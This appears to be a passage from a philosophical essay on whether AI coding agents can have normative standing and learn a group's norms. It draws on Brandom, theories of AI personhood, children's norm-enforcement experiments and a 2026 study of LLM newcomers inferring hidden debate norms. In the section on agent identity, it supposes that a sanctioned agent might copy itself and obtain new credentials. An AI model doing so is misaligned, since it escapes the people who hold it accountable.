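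*From Practical Attitude to Normative Status* defends Brandom by comparing norms to paper money. A banknote has value because people accept it as having value, and each person is right to accept it because the others do. The practice is circular, but describing it accurately isn't circular reasoning. This seems right about money and greetings, but it fits sums less well. If everybody stopped accepting a currency, it would be worthless, but 26 and 47 made 73 even while the whole class said 63. The comparison explains how people can jointly bind themselves to *some* standard of addition, but leaves it unclear why that standard applies beyond what they jointly accept.

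None of this revives the claim that a standard from others cannot be a learner's own, because the explanation, if it is circular, is as circular for Ana's attitudes as for any machine's. But it does limit what the evidence can establish. Someone who describes a learner's corrections, protests and second thoughts purely as dispositions will find no normative attitudes in an agent that repairs its untested quartile function, or in Ana when she crosses out 63.

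## Can an AI agent take part in a practice, or can it only be assessed by one?

Suppose nobody had given the coding agent any tests, and it had delivered its first draft of `median`, which returns the upper middle value for lists of even length. A shop with eight assistants uses the function to pay a bonus to everyone who sells more than the week's median. Four assistants should get the bonus, but only three sold more than the upper middle value, so the fourth doesn't get hers. She complains to the manager, who complains to the programmer who installed the function. The programmer may then complain to the company that sells the agent. If Ana had worked out the median by hand and made the same mistake, the manager would have complained to Ana.

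Someone has *normative standing* in a practice if others can hold them to commitments, challenge them for reasons and sanction them. Ana has it and the coding agent apparently does not. This difference matters seriously on the scorekeeping account, because if commitments exist only among those who hold each other to them, an agent without standing could produce correct medians without being committed to any of them.

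### A position in a practice

Fenoglio holds the most uncompromising version of this view. He calls an exchange between a person and a language model *asymmetric communication*, and he gives three conditions that define it:

- Only the person who receives an output enforces its correctness.
- Only people are accountable for what follows from it.
- The output has no practical standing until people take it up. If nobody reads it, it counts for nothing, and if somebody reads and rejects it, it counts only as a move that she considered and discarded.

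These conditions are meant to apply however capable the model is. In Fenoglio's view, greater fluency only makes people more likely to forget them. He applies the conditions even to experiments in which researchers insert a representation of a concept into a model's internal activity and ask the model what it notices. Models sometimes report the concept, though unreliably. He accepts this result but says it shows only a causal link between a state and a report. The report would be a commitment only if others could challenge it and the model could lose its entitlement to make it. His criterion is "not behavioral but positional", so no behaviour could satisfy it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

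The condition about uptake doesn't separate agents from people. Fenoglio bases it on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that *all* communication is complete only when a receiver interprets it. By that condition, a sum that Ana mutters in an empty room has no standing either, because nobody is there to interpret it.

The condition about correctness looks like a better reason to exclude the agent, but in the original `median` run the agent seems to meet it. The first draft failed a test, and the agent acted on the failure without anyone reading the draft or the test result. Fenoglio could answer that the user had written the test. He makes a similar point about an AI design by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which one module scores possible outcomes. He says an engineer has fixed what matters in that system, whereas participants in a practice can contest and revise what matters.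 But a beginner cannot revise much either, and her teacher sets the exercises. So the case against counting the agent as a participant depends mainly on accountability.

### Who stands behind a claim

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that something that cannot be accountable cannot assert anything. On the scorekeeping account, asserting a claim is an action, and the speaker has to answer for it as she would for any other. But most people who write about the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. It follows that a machine cannot assert that the median is 2.5, and that its output gives people a reason to believe this only if someone accepts responsibility for that output. They call this problem a "testimony gap", after the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

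If a customer questions a figure that Ana supplied, her colleague can say "Ana worked it out" and send the customer to Ana, who has to answer for it. A programmer who says the same of an AI agent has not sent the customer to anyone who has to answer for the figure.

Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation of why machines cannot be responsible is that we can hold someone responsible only if we can conceive of her feeling remorse. They say we distinguish remorse from irritation at the consequences by her face and tone of voice, and they ask what it would mean to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but say their argument requires only the conclusion that machines are not moral agents.

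Even that conclusion may not be enough, because answering for a sum requires less than moral responsibility does. A seven-year-old has little moral responsibility, but her teacher can still ask why she wrote 63 and stop relying on her answers until they improve. Sparrow and Flenady themselves mention that people who make bad claims may be left out of later discussions, and people could leave out an unreliable agent too, without looking for signs of remorse.

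Another example, from Brandom, is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. She doesn't understand what she has said, because she is not about to grab her favourite toy and run. She fails because of something she cannot yet do, not because of her position among the adults. An agent would fail in the same way if it warned that its function crashes on empty lists and then ran the function on one. If it checked for empty lists first, it would pass, at least on this point.

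Some philosophers would place chatbots, like children learning to talk, between tools and speakers. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, rejects the comparison with children. He thinks that early learners partly grasp which claims support or exclude which others, while language models don't grasp this at all, because the norms they respond to concern which words tend to occur together. People who correct a child also take her to have committed herself to something, whereas feedback in training only adjusts a model's statistics. Sambrotta concludes that the models conform to rules without following them and that their outputs are simulated assertions, which he calls "degenerate speech acts".

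This describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, better than later stages. If developers reward an agent for code that passes tests, very likely text earns nothing when the code fails, and quite different programs earn the same reward when they work. The reward still only shifts probabilities, as Sambrotta could reply, but one could also describe the changing connections in Ana's brain without mentioning inference. His contrast with children is also too sharp for the start of learning, since a toddler who has just begun to say "ball" hardly grasps what follows from calling something a ball.

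Sambrotta also denies that a chatbot asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does, because there is usually no identifiable person behind what it says. Coding agents differ because a programmer who accepts an agent's function into a shop's software vouches for it under her own name. This closes the testimony gap in the way that Sparrow and Flenady require, and it also confirms that the standing is hers.

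### Can the ability to talk be broken down?

Fenoglio, Sparrow and Flenady, and Sambrotta all build on Brandom's scorekeeping account, but Brandom gave behaviour more weight as evidence than they do. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* (2007), he accepted the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human speaker. He saw "just no point" in denying that such a machine really talks, provided that it is indistinguishable in conversations of any length and on any topic. For Brandom, talking includes undertaking commitments, so behaviour could show that a machine undertakes them. Fenoglio therefore cannot rely on Brandom for his claim that no behaviour could show this.

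What Brandom doubted was that a computer program could pass. He thought that the usual debate about whether thinking consists in manipulating symbols missed the main issue, which was whether the ability to talk can be broken down into simpler abilities. A breakdown of this kind has to meet two conditions:

1. An algorithm can put the target ability together from the simpler ones.
2. Something could have each of the simpler abilities without having the target ability.

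Long division meets both conditions, because it reduces to multiplying and subtracting, which people can learn before they can divide. Wiggling a finger probably does not, since nobody does it by doing something simpler. For talking, the simpler abilities must be ones that a creature without language could have. Without the second condition, the claim would be trivial, because the ability to talk could count as its own sole component.

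Brandom's best candidate for an obstacle was *updating*, the ability to adjust one's other beliefs when one of them changes. Language makes this difficult because speakers can describe endlessly many properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When the fridge switches on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, including those in the floor, but nobody has to reconsider whether the floor will bear their weight. Speakers can't rule out such properties in advance, because someone could always invent a situation in which one mattered, so they have to judge for each inference which properties they can ignore.

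Creatures without language cannot ignore fridgeons, because they could never attend to them. Brandom inferred that there was no reason to expect an algorithm to build the ability to ignore fridgeons from abilities that such creatures have. He did not claim a "knock-down argument", and he called this last step somewhat delicate. The step does look weak, because a skill can be built from abilities that don't include it. Someone who can only multiply and subtract cannot divide, yet division breaks down into multiplying and subtracting. The fact that a creature lacks a skill is therefore no evidence that the skill can't be built from abilities the creature has.

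Language models are a reason to question the same step. Running one consists of a huge number of operations, such as multiplying and adding, that a pocket calculator can do. If a model can tell what a change of belief affects and what it leaves alone, then that skill does break down into abilities that need no language. People can test whether a model can do this, for instance by checking whether the agent revises its quartile function along with `median` but leaves its sorting function as it was.

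### Algorithms and training

Brandom noticed that his argument might imply that infants, who start without language, could never learn to talk. He answered that training can produce an ability even if no algorithm could assemble it from earlier ones. People can specify in advance what a device that multiplies and subtracts needs in order to divide, but not what enables a child to catch a ball after enough practice. That depends on the kind of creature she is, and the only way to find out whether a course of training works is to try it.

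Brandom described the basic unit of training as a stimulus, the trainee's response, the trainer's response to that, and a resulting change in how the trainee is disposed to respond. Reinforcement learning has all four parts: a prompt, an output, a reward and an adjustment of the model's parameters. So a language model fits both sides of his contrast between algorithms and training. A computer runs it by an algorithm, but no programmer wrote the steps for deciding what is relevant to what. Instead, developers trained a network and then checked what it could do.

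Brandom was not discussing such systems in 2007. A critic could say that training turns infants into speakers only because they already share so much with their trainers, such as their bodies and ways of reacting. This may well be right, but it is a claim about what training can do for a given kind of learner, which Brandom said could "only be settled empirically".

Training can follow an algorithm. Brandom considered addition a solved problem for teachers whose pupils can already count. A flowchart of lessons and tests, in which each result determines the next exercise, teaches all of them to add. He had heard that nobody had yet found such a method for subtraction or fractions. Nobody thinks that pupils who learned to add by the flowchart have less of a norm of addition than pupils who were taught less systematically.

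It is harder to say whether the trainer's response to a model is really a sanction. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that it is. They treat negative feedback from human raters as normative sanctioning and hold that the raters and the model establish correctness between them. The raters' preferences train a reward model, and for each pair of responses this training reduces the quantity

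−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *r*₁ is the score of the preferred response and *r*₂ is the score of the other. The quantity is about 0.69 if the scores are equal and about 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2. Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The formula records only which response the rater preferred. A rater who prefers an elegant correct proof to a clumsy correct one has not treated either as a mistake, so her ranking is not a sanction on the clumsy proof. A failed unit test is closer to a sanction, since it marks an output as wrong and not just second best. But Sambrotta could still object that a teacher who corrects Ana takes her to have committed herself to 63, whereas a developer who rewards passing code need not think the model has committed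 itself to anything. Arai and Tsugawa do not claim to have settled this, and they leave open whether language models use concepts in reasoning as people do.

### Standing that a community confers

If standing is a position, people can presumably create such positions. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that people have always done so. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer to solve practical problems, and they think communities can confer some of these without the others. An AI agent might be subject to sanctions without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

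Their examples include ships and a river. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has done, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and recognised it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to look after it. Leibo and colleagues would treat an AI agent like a ship if it earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it caused harm, a court could seize its funds or shut down its software.

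This proposal fits Fenoglio's view, since he too regards standing as something people confer. But a conferred status may involve very little. The ship cannot explain the collision, withdraw a claim or steer more carefully next time. The court has given claimants something to sue, but it has not brought the ship into the practice of navigation. If a law made the `median` agent liable in the same way, the agent would still be only something that other people assess. Leibo and colleagues might not object, because they ask only which obligations it is useful to assign. But this limit matters to anyone who wants to know whether the norms of programming are the agent's own.

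On a rival view, a person must have certain abilities. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, take two of them from the political philosopher John Rawls. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and to act from them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good in life. They argue that neither requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so on their view a machine could have standing without being able to feel remorse. They think developers may soon be able to build systems with both abilities, though they do not think today's agents have them or that later ones will acquire them by accident.

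For Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a system with both abilities would be entitled to make claims on others even if no one had agreed to listen, and a community that refused to listen would be treating it unjustly. Leibo and colleagues can say only that a different arrangement would work better, because on their account there is no fact about the system that the community could get wrong.

### Does lacking a position mean lacking norms?

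One of the precedents that Leibo and colleagues cite is a problem for the positional argument. In Roman law, an owner could give an enslaved man a fund, the *peculium*, to run a business with, and the owner was then liable for the business up to the value of the fund. Suppose such a man kept a shop and gave a customer too little change. The owner would be legally accountable, much as the programmer is when `median` is wrong. This wouldn't show that the shopkeeper had no norms of arithmetic. His lack of legal standing resulted from other people's decisions and was no evidence about whether he could count or cared about counting correctly.

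Fenoglio could reply that scorekeeping is not a matter of law. Customers argued with the shopkeeper, he argued back, and the people he worked with corrected him and accepted his corrections, so he had a position in the practice regardless of the law. That seems right, but people also argue with coding agents, ask them for reasons and stop trusting them, and the agents defend their code or revise it. If informal exchanges gave the shopkeeper a position, why don't they give the agent one? The obvious answer is that he understood the challenges and took himself to be bound by them, while the agent merely produces suitable text. This may be true, but it is a claim about the agent and not about its position, so it needs the kind of evidence that Fenoglio says could never be relevant to the question.

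Behaviour can be evidence about someone's standing without being the same thing as that standing. Sparrow and Flenady report another of Brandom's examples, in which a woman considers herself a good chess player. She has that status only if players she recognises as good also recognise her as good, which they do based on her games.

Novices complicate this, because people treat them as participants before their behaviour warrants it, expecting that they will become answerable. As Leibo and colleagues observe of modern Western societies, a person has few rights and responsibilities at birth and gains more as she grows up. The expectation is about the child herself. People have little reason to expect the same of the `median` agent, because each new session starts without the lessons of the previous one. Its developers may replace it with a better model, but expecting more of the replacement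 is no reason to treat this agent as a novice.

Some parts of a person's standing don't depend on what others expect her to become. For example, people protect adults who will never be able to answer for themselves, but don't hold them to commitments. So the expectation that a novice will learn to answer for herself explains only why others already correct her and ask her for reasons, which is the part of her standing that matters here.

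### What answering for a mistake would require

Suppose the shop's manager wants to hold the coding agent itself answerable for the missing bonus. The agent delivered the function on Monday, and she complains on Thursday.

The agent would have to know what it did on Monday. Without a record of what it claimed, it can apologise for the function, but it cannot defend or withdraw the claim. Developers can supply a log, and relying on one is no defect, since shopkeepers also rely on ledgers. The agent would then have to treat the log as a record of its own commitments, not just another document, much as a new clerk keeps the promises her predecessor made. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require continuity of commitments and stable dispositions as well as memory. They are unsure whether anything could be a person for only a few minutes, so they do not consider a bare language model a candidate for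 personhood.

It must also be clear which agent is answerable. The model that wrote `median` may be running in thousands of other sessions that had nothing to do with the bonus. Leibo and colleagues therefore identify an agent with its history of interactions, its data, its tools and the code that connects them, and they deal with the underlying model separately. But an agent that faces a sanction might copy itself and get new credentials, as some companies avoid their debts by closing and reopening under another name. This is much harder for people, who cannot easily change their bodies or everyone they know. Leibo and colleagues sketch two ways to create a similar obstacle for agents.

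| | Individualist scheme | Relational scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies an agent | A permanent identifier, tied to its code and to a human operator if there is one | Its roles, such as whom it works for and who supervises it |
| What registration may require | A deposit, which the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules | A supervisor who agrees to monitor it, and perhaps acceptance by its peers |
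| Who bears the sanction | The agent, and its operator if anyone can find one | Mainly the agent, but also its supervisor, peers and organisation |
| What happens to new copies | They may start on probation or be barred | They inherit the reputation of the agents they came from |

An apprentice's position is closer to the relational scheme. While she is learning, she answers to her master, who answers to the customer for her work, so she can have standing even if complaints reach someone else first. The same could be true of a coding agent whose programmer passes complaints on to it, if the agent could use them after the current session ends.

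Finally, a sanction has to change what the agent does. Leibo and colleagues mention seizing an agent's funds, cutting off its access to networks and cancelling its registration. They also cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that the threat of a sanction cannot deter an agent without property, because it has nothing to lose. The purposes they give for sanctions include satisfying people's wish for justice and taking a faulty system out of use, both of which a court can achieve by selling a ship. Deterrence and reform, however, require the agent itself to behave differently.

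Retraining would change the agent's behavior, but the agent might never connect the change with the bonus. If the manager told Ana to have her medians checked for the next ten weeks, she would know what the rule was for. She could take more care, argue that the sales figures had been wrong, or ask for the rule to end once her record had improved. The manager could impose the same rule on a coding agent today. She would be holding the agent to account, and not just guarding against its errors, if the agent could use its record of Monday's mistake to check even-length lists in later work and could tell her when the rule was unfair.

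## Do children and AI agents learn a group's norms in the same way?

Suppose a programmer joins a software project that has no written rules for contributors. Every change the maintainers have accepted begins with a ticket number. One maintainer also writes only in lower case, and another ends his messages with a joke. The programmer submits a change without a ticket number and hears nothing. She submits it again with a number but no joke, and a maintainer replies. A week later she tells another newcomer, "You have to put the number first."

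The programmer worked out a norm from a group's behaviour and then enforced it on someone else. The ability to do both was one of the conditions that might separate an apprentice from a test-checking agent. Psychologists have studied both abilities in small children, and a 2026 experiment tested whether language models can work out a norm from a group's behaviour.

### A puppet that breaks the rules

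Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German-speaking homes. An experimenter showed each child two ways to get a block into a gutter at the end of a board: pushing it with a bat, or tilting the board until it slid in. Then a puppet called Max, worked by a second experimenter, came back and tilted the board.

| | What the experimenter had shown | What Max announced | What Max did |
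|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental condition | Pushing is "daxing"; tilting is an accident | He is going to dax | Tilted the board |
| Control condition | Pushing and tilting are both fine, and neither has a name | He is going to show the child something | Tilted the board |

Max's action, tilting, was the same in both conditions, but it was a mistake in only one. The researchers distinguished *normative protest*, such as "It does not go like this!", from *imperative protest*, such as "Take the stick!" Three-year-olds produced more normative protest when tilting was a mistake, but two-year-olds did not. When the researchers counted both kinds of protest, the children protested more when tilting was a mistake, and the two ages did not reliably differ.

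The children in the control condition had learned no rule that Max could break, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which every child learned one. Another 24 three-year-olds first built things with blocks and then learned a game, also called daxing. In this game one block served as a die, and players could put a block through a hole in a wall only if the die landed blue side up. Max then came in and just built with the blocks. In one condition he had said he was going to dax too, and in the other that he would rather build. The three-year-olds protested much more when he had said he was going to dax. So did 24 two-year-olds who learned an easier version, although they hardly used normative words.

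A dislike of building cannot explain this result, since Max built in both conditions. The children also lost nothing through his mistake. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, a review, interprets such protests as concern for how things are going in the group, because children say how "we" do something and not just what they want.

The experiment has two limits. Children who stepped in more often during the warm-up, when Max made practical mistakes such as forgetting a tool, also protested more later, so a shy child may notice a mistake and say nothing. The experimenter also taught the game by name, so the children did not have to work out its rules. The results are therefore evidence that children enforce norms, but not of how they discover them.

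### Is protest only a learned response?

The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that early protest involves any thought about rules. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she argues that it can be explained by general learning processes that people share with many other animals. People and animals tend to like what is familiar and to be upset by unexpected events. A child who has just seen an adult put an object in one place is uncomfortable when a puppet puts it elsewhere. The child has also learned that saying "Stop!" can end things she dislikes, and that adults may respond warmly when she objects to something they consider wrong. On this account, a small child protests without classifying the puppet's action as incorrect. Children learn to think in terms of rules gradually, largely from what other people say about rules, and are still learning to do so until adulthood.

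Familiarity alone does not explain the results of the block experiment, because the children had seen equal amounts of building in both conditions. But Heyes allows for familiarity in similar circumstances, which here include Max's announcement. "I'm going to dax" leads a child to expect moves from the game, so building surprises her, whereas "I'd rather build" leads her to expect building. The children could therefore still have disliked being surprised, even though the control condition rules out a dislike of building.

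Children form expectations about approval before they start to protest. In *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen when infants are surprised. The infants showed surprise when others disapproved of someone who had acted like everyone else, and when others approved of someone who had acted differently. Köster and Hepach conclude that infants already grasp a basic feature of norms. A more cautious interpretation is that the infants had learned how people usually react to conformity, which they could do without thinking that anyone was wrong.

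Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also question how much the puppet procedure can reveal about normative understanding. One way to test the learning account is to check whether children are rewarded for enforcing rules. *How to Dax?*, a later study, used two games from the original procedure and asked kindergarten children to rate how much they liked playing with one another. Children's readiness to enforce the rules was unrelated to their popularity. So enforcing rules does not seem to make children more popular, though approval from adults might still reward it.

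Other findings are harder to explain as surprise. Three-year-olds protest when someone treats an object as pretend soap after the players have agreed that it is a pretend sandwich. Preschoolers also hold everybody to moral norms but only members of their own group to conventional ones. The learning account could explain both findings if children form different expectations for each agreement and each group. But children who did that, and objected only to the people an agreement covers, would be making almost the same distinctions as children who follow a rule.

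### Rules that children make up themselves

In the puppet experiments, children may have enforced the rules because an adult had introduced them. Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello (2014), in *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, gave five-year-olds in Germany a task without any rules from adults. The task used a marble run about four metres long, with three places where a child had to turn a switch or guide the marbles with a hand or finger. No child could reach all three, so the children had to cooperate to get the marbles into a bucket and win small prizes. The experimenter told them the goal, pretended not to know how the run worked, and left the room.

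Six groups of three played seven rounds on each of two days. On the third day, each of these 18 children played with two newcomers. The researchers classified 9,614 remarks from all three days:

- 6,364 described something.
- 2,516 were imperatives, such as "Give me the marble".
- 734, or about 8%, used normative words such as "must", "may" or "right".

Children made normative remarks most often in the first round of the first day and in the first round with the newcomers. General remarks, such as "Marbles always go here", were rare until the newcomers arrived, and then the experienced children made them. They told the newcomers how it was done, although they could truthfully have said just that they had played this way the day before.

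Some of these remarks may have been about the mechanism, since a marble that took the wrong path was lost. But one group of boys made a rule that the mechanism did not require. If a marble missed the bucket or jumped out, they put it back at the start and risked losing it, although they had already seen the experimenter count such marbles towards their prizes. All three boys later taught the rule to their newcomers in normative language. A girl in another group proposed waiting for four marbles before emptying the bucket, but her teammates refused, and she did not teach this to anyone.

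Göckeritz and colleagues treat these cases as anecdotes, and they could not rule out that the children thought they had discovered a rule made by adults. Still, rewards do not easily explain the boys' rule, because following it put their prizes at risk. Heyes could reply that people come to enjoy a familiar action for its own sake. That might explain why the boys kept replaying marbles, but it explains less well why they would tell newcomers that they had to do it too.

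The puppet and marble experiments both tested German-speaking children, and children may not enforce norms in the same way everywhere. Some societies have many strict norms and little tolerance for breaking them, while others are more relaxed. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a study from the Congo Basin, reports that differences between societies in how children share begin to increase at about seven to ten years of age. We would expect such differences if children learn the content of norms from those around them, but they don't show whether children are born with a special ability to learn norms.

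### From an action to a norm

Three-year-olds need little evidence to infer a norm. According to the Congo Basin study's review of earlier experiments, they protest when someone uses an object wrongly after seeing an adult use it correctly just once. Göckeritz and colleagues add that children can infer a norm when they merely happen to see an adult act deliberately, as if she knew what she was doing, even if she uses no normative words and doesn't seem to be teaching.

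Children infer norms so readily that they will sometimes infer one that does not exist. Suppose an adult taps a box twice before opening it, and a child copies the tapping, although it does nothing. Copying unnecessary actions like this is called *over-imitation*. The child may be making a reasonable guess about a norm rather than misunderstanding how the box works. The adult obviously knows how to open the box but taps it anyway, so perhaps tapping is part of how one is supposed to do it.

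People of all ages also tend to treat what is common as correct. Heyes describes an experiment in which researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave explanations such as "that's not allowed". In another experiment, adults learned about an invented hunting tool called a stagnar. The length they considered normal depended on both how long stagnars usually were and how long they ought to be for hunting.

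Children distinguish a group's norms from one person's tastes, at least when someone points out the difference. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* reports an experiment in which children aged about three and a half chose the items they liked for a pretend tea party, and then another person recommended different ones. The children gave up their own choice more often when the person described the recommendation as what people always do than when the person described it as a personal preference. It made no difference whether the person was an adult or a child. The children still conformed to the norm only 28% of the time.

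### A newcomer to a debate

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) gave language models a problem much like the programmer's. Three AI agents debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them follow their community's norm, which the third, a newcomer, doesn't know. The two share their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's latest message complies with the norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning, so it benefits from learning the norm.

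The researchers wrote 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a check mark, beginning with the invented word "gramblix", replacing "and" with "drendal", or using the word "true" exactly twice. A model could not have learned from its training data that this community enforced them. The newcomer worked through 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion for each. At first it only watched the other two, then took part more and more often.

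In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to help it. It almost never learned to comply, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Replacing its small model with Claude Sonnet, a much stronger one from Anthropic, made little difference to how often it followed the norms.

This version may underestimate what the models could do, because nobody had told the newcomer that the community had a norm. It had only been instructed to find constructive ways to resume the discussion if other agents were unwilling to engage. Children sometimes benefit from a hint too. In one experiment that the Congo Basin study cites, German children aged six to nine were more likely to share when an adult told them to share as they thought they should than when she told them to share as they wished. But the programmer worked out why the maintainers had not replied without being told to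 look for a norm.

Wynn and colleagues then added a *normative module*, in which another model revises the newcomer's message before the other agents see it. They compared four designs.

| Module | What it does | What its instructions reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Rewrites the message to match the patterns in past debates | Nothing about a norm |
| Infer and edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to comply | Some agents know a norm and are unhelpful if others break it |
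| Contrastive | Compares messages from the established agents with newcomer messages that they refused to answer, then states a rule and applies it | Breaking the norm leads to exclusion, and the norm may concern words, symbols or format |
| Theory of mind | Also estimates what each established agent believes about the norm and how strongly it enforces it | The agents follow a hidden norm about features such as words, symbols or format |

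These modules gave the agents far more help than the children in the puppet experiments had, although the children learned the rules directly. The contrastive module, for instance, starts with the information that a hidden norm exists, that breaking it leads to exclusion, and that it probably concerns something on the surface of the text. The agent only has to find out which feature matters.

### Which norms the agents could follow

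The modules helped a great deal, but how much depended on the model running them. Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three models tested, did best. On average, 69% of the newcomer's messages complied with the norm when Gemma revised them, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Results varied most for the method that infers a rule and then applies it, which reached 63% with Gemma but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen.

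Compliance averaged 61% for norms that required a single small addition, 32% for norms that required keeping track of the whole message, and 17% for norms that required an exact number of something. Newcomers included a check mark 79% of the time, but used "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. This difference probably has as much to do with carrying out a norm as with discovering it. A person who understood that she had to use "true" exactly twice might also lose count.

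With direct editing, Qwen began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax", another invented word, only 2% of the time when that was required. A person who had understood either norm would presumably find the other just as easy. Wynn and colleagues suggest that such results may depend on how a model divides words into pieces, on patterns it learned in training, or on which examples it saw. Some failures may also come from the experiment's instructions, which told the contrastive module's editor to produce plain text without special characters, although many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji.

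Direct editing did best on average, with 61% compliance, even though its instructions never mentioned a norm and it never stated one. It could succeed just by making the newcomer's messages look like those of the established agents. The result is therefore good evidence that the newcomer acted in accord with a norm, but very weak evidence that it followed one. The theory-of-mind module did not gain much from more elaborate reasoning about other agents. In a smaller test with Qwen on six norms, it reached 20.0% compliance. Having it also estimate what the established agents thought of the newcomer raised this to 21.1%, but updating its beliefs then took 40% more calls to the model.

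### Habits that nobody enforces

The programmer left out the joke because it was one maintainer's habit. To test whether their newcomers could do the same, Wynn and colleagues gave established agents individual habits that had nothing to do with access to the debate. One agent might, for example, put a star in its messages or use the word "side". A newcomer could ignore these habits and still get full answers.

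The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm most often also tended to copy the most habits. In one debate, where the norm required only a lightning bolt, the theory-of-mind module produced a rule requiring the lightning bolt, a star, "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, where the norm was a star, the contrastive module produced a rule that every message had to include "velmish". The two modules that used refusals copied somewhat less than the method that inferred a rule only from compliant messages, but they still copied habits that had no effect on access.

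The researchers conclude that the agents imitate without understanding which behaviour the group enforces, but this is too strong for direct editing. It was instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts, which included the habits, so it was following instructions when it copied them. The evidence is stronger for the contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which were instructed to find the simplest rule that explained the refusals.

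Many newcomers copied habits more often than they followed the norm, but this comparison may also be misleading, because the researchers counted a message as over-imitation if it contained *any* of the habits. Suppose there are three habits and a newcomer copies each one independently in 30% of its messages. It will then copy at least one habit in about 66% of its messages (1 − 0.7³). If it followed the norm in half of its messages, it could seem to prefer the habits, even though it copied each one less often than it followed the norm. Some habits could also occur by accident, since an answer may contain the word "side" without the newcomer having copied it.

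A newcomer may have a good reason to copy everything, because a star takes up almost no space, while leaving out a required symbol means losing the others' help. The only sure way to learn that the star is optional is to leave it out and see whether the others still reply, as the programmer did with the joke. A newcomer could also compare the two established agents, because an enforced norm appears in the messages of both. The modules worked from past debates and had no instructions to plan such tests, but might have done better if they could have run them.

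### When copying is expensive

If an agent copies habits as a precaution, it should stop when copying them leads to losses. Preschoolers behaved similarly in a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, which Wynn and colleagues cite. They copied needless actions less when doing so caused a material loss. This suggests that their over-imitation is partly a decision about whether an action is worth the loss, not just a reflex.

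Wynn and colleagues made the group's habits hard to copy by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, or going through the alphabet in alliterative sentences. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A sonnet could easily take up half of the 200 words, leaving little room for the answer or the norm.

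Accuracy and compliance fell steeply for nearly all modules and models. With Gemma, the best model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than half. Scores fell most for the modules and models that had copied the largest number of low-effort habits, and the researchers infer that these newcomers kept copying. They may be right, but a newcomer can lose accuracy without copying a high-effort habit such as writing a sonnet. The high-effort habits also lengthened the past debates and made them harder to read, so a module might have missed a small symbol in the middle of twelve numbered steps. Counting how often newcomers copied the high-effort habits would settle the question.

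The contrast with children is less well established than it looks, because nobody gave the two groups the same task. In studies, preschoolers copied less when copying meant giving something up, and these AI newcomers did worse when it did. But the children could watch an adult's whole body and see in front of them what they would give up, while the agents had only text. The children had also already spent several years among people who approve and disapprove of things, whereas each newcomer had 50 questions.

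Another limit is that the newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B, and none of the models in the modules was among the strongest available in 2026. Wynn and colleagues argue that the gap is not merely a result of scale or poor prompting. Their figures give some reason to doubt this, because average compliance was nearly twice as high with Gemma as with the weaker models. But Gemma also copied habits, and Claude Sonnet did badly with memory alone. A stronger model with a good module might do much better, or it might imitate more fluently without becoming more selective.

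### Do AI agents enforce norms of their own accord?

In the debate experiment, the established agents refused to answer a newcomer that broke the norm. People use this kind of exclusion as a sanction. But the researchers had told these agents the norm and arranged for them to refuse, so the refusals are not evidence that AI agents enforce norms unprompted. The experiment was designed to test how a newcomer responds to enforcement.

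Some evidence suggests that AI agents can form conventions without being taught them. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of agents that started without any language. Each agent needed to know its partner's state but could observe only its own, and the two could communicate only through a few symbols. The agents developed a code in which messages mainly carried information about the sender. They also learned to detect when the message they received back differed from the one they had meant to send. As a control, the researchers fed an agent its own symbols from a different episode to check that its response depended on what it had just sent, not merely on the symbols being familiar.

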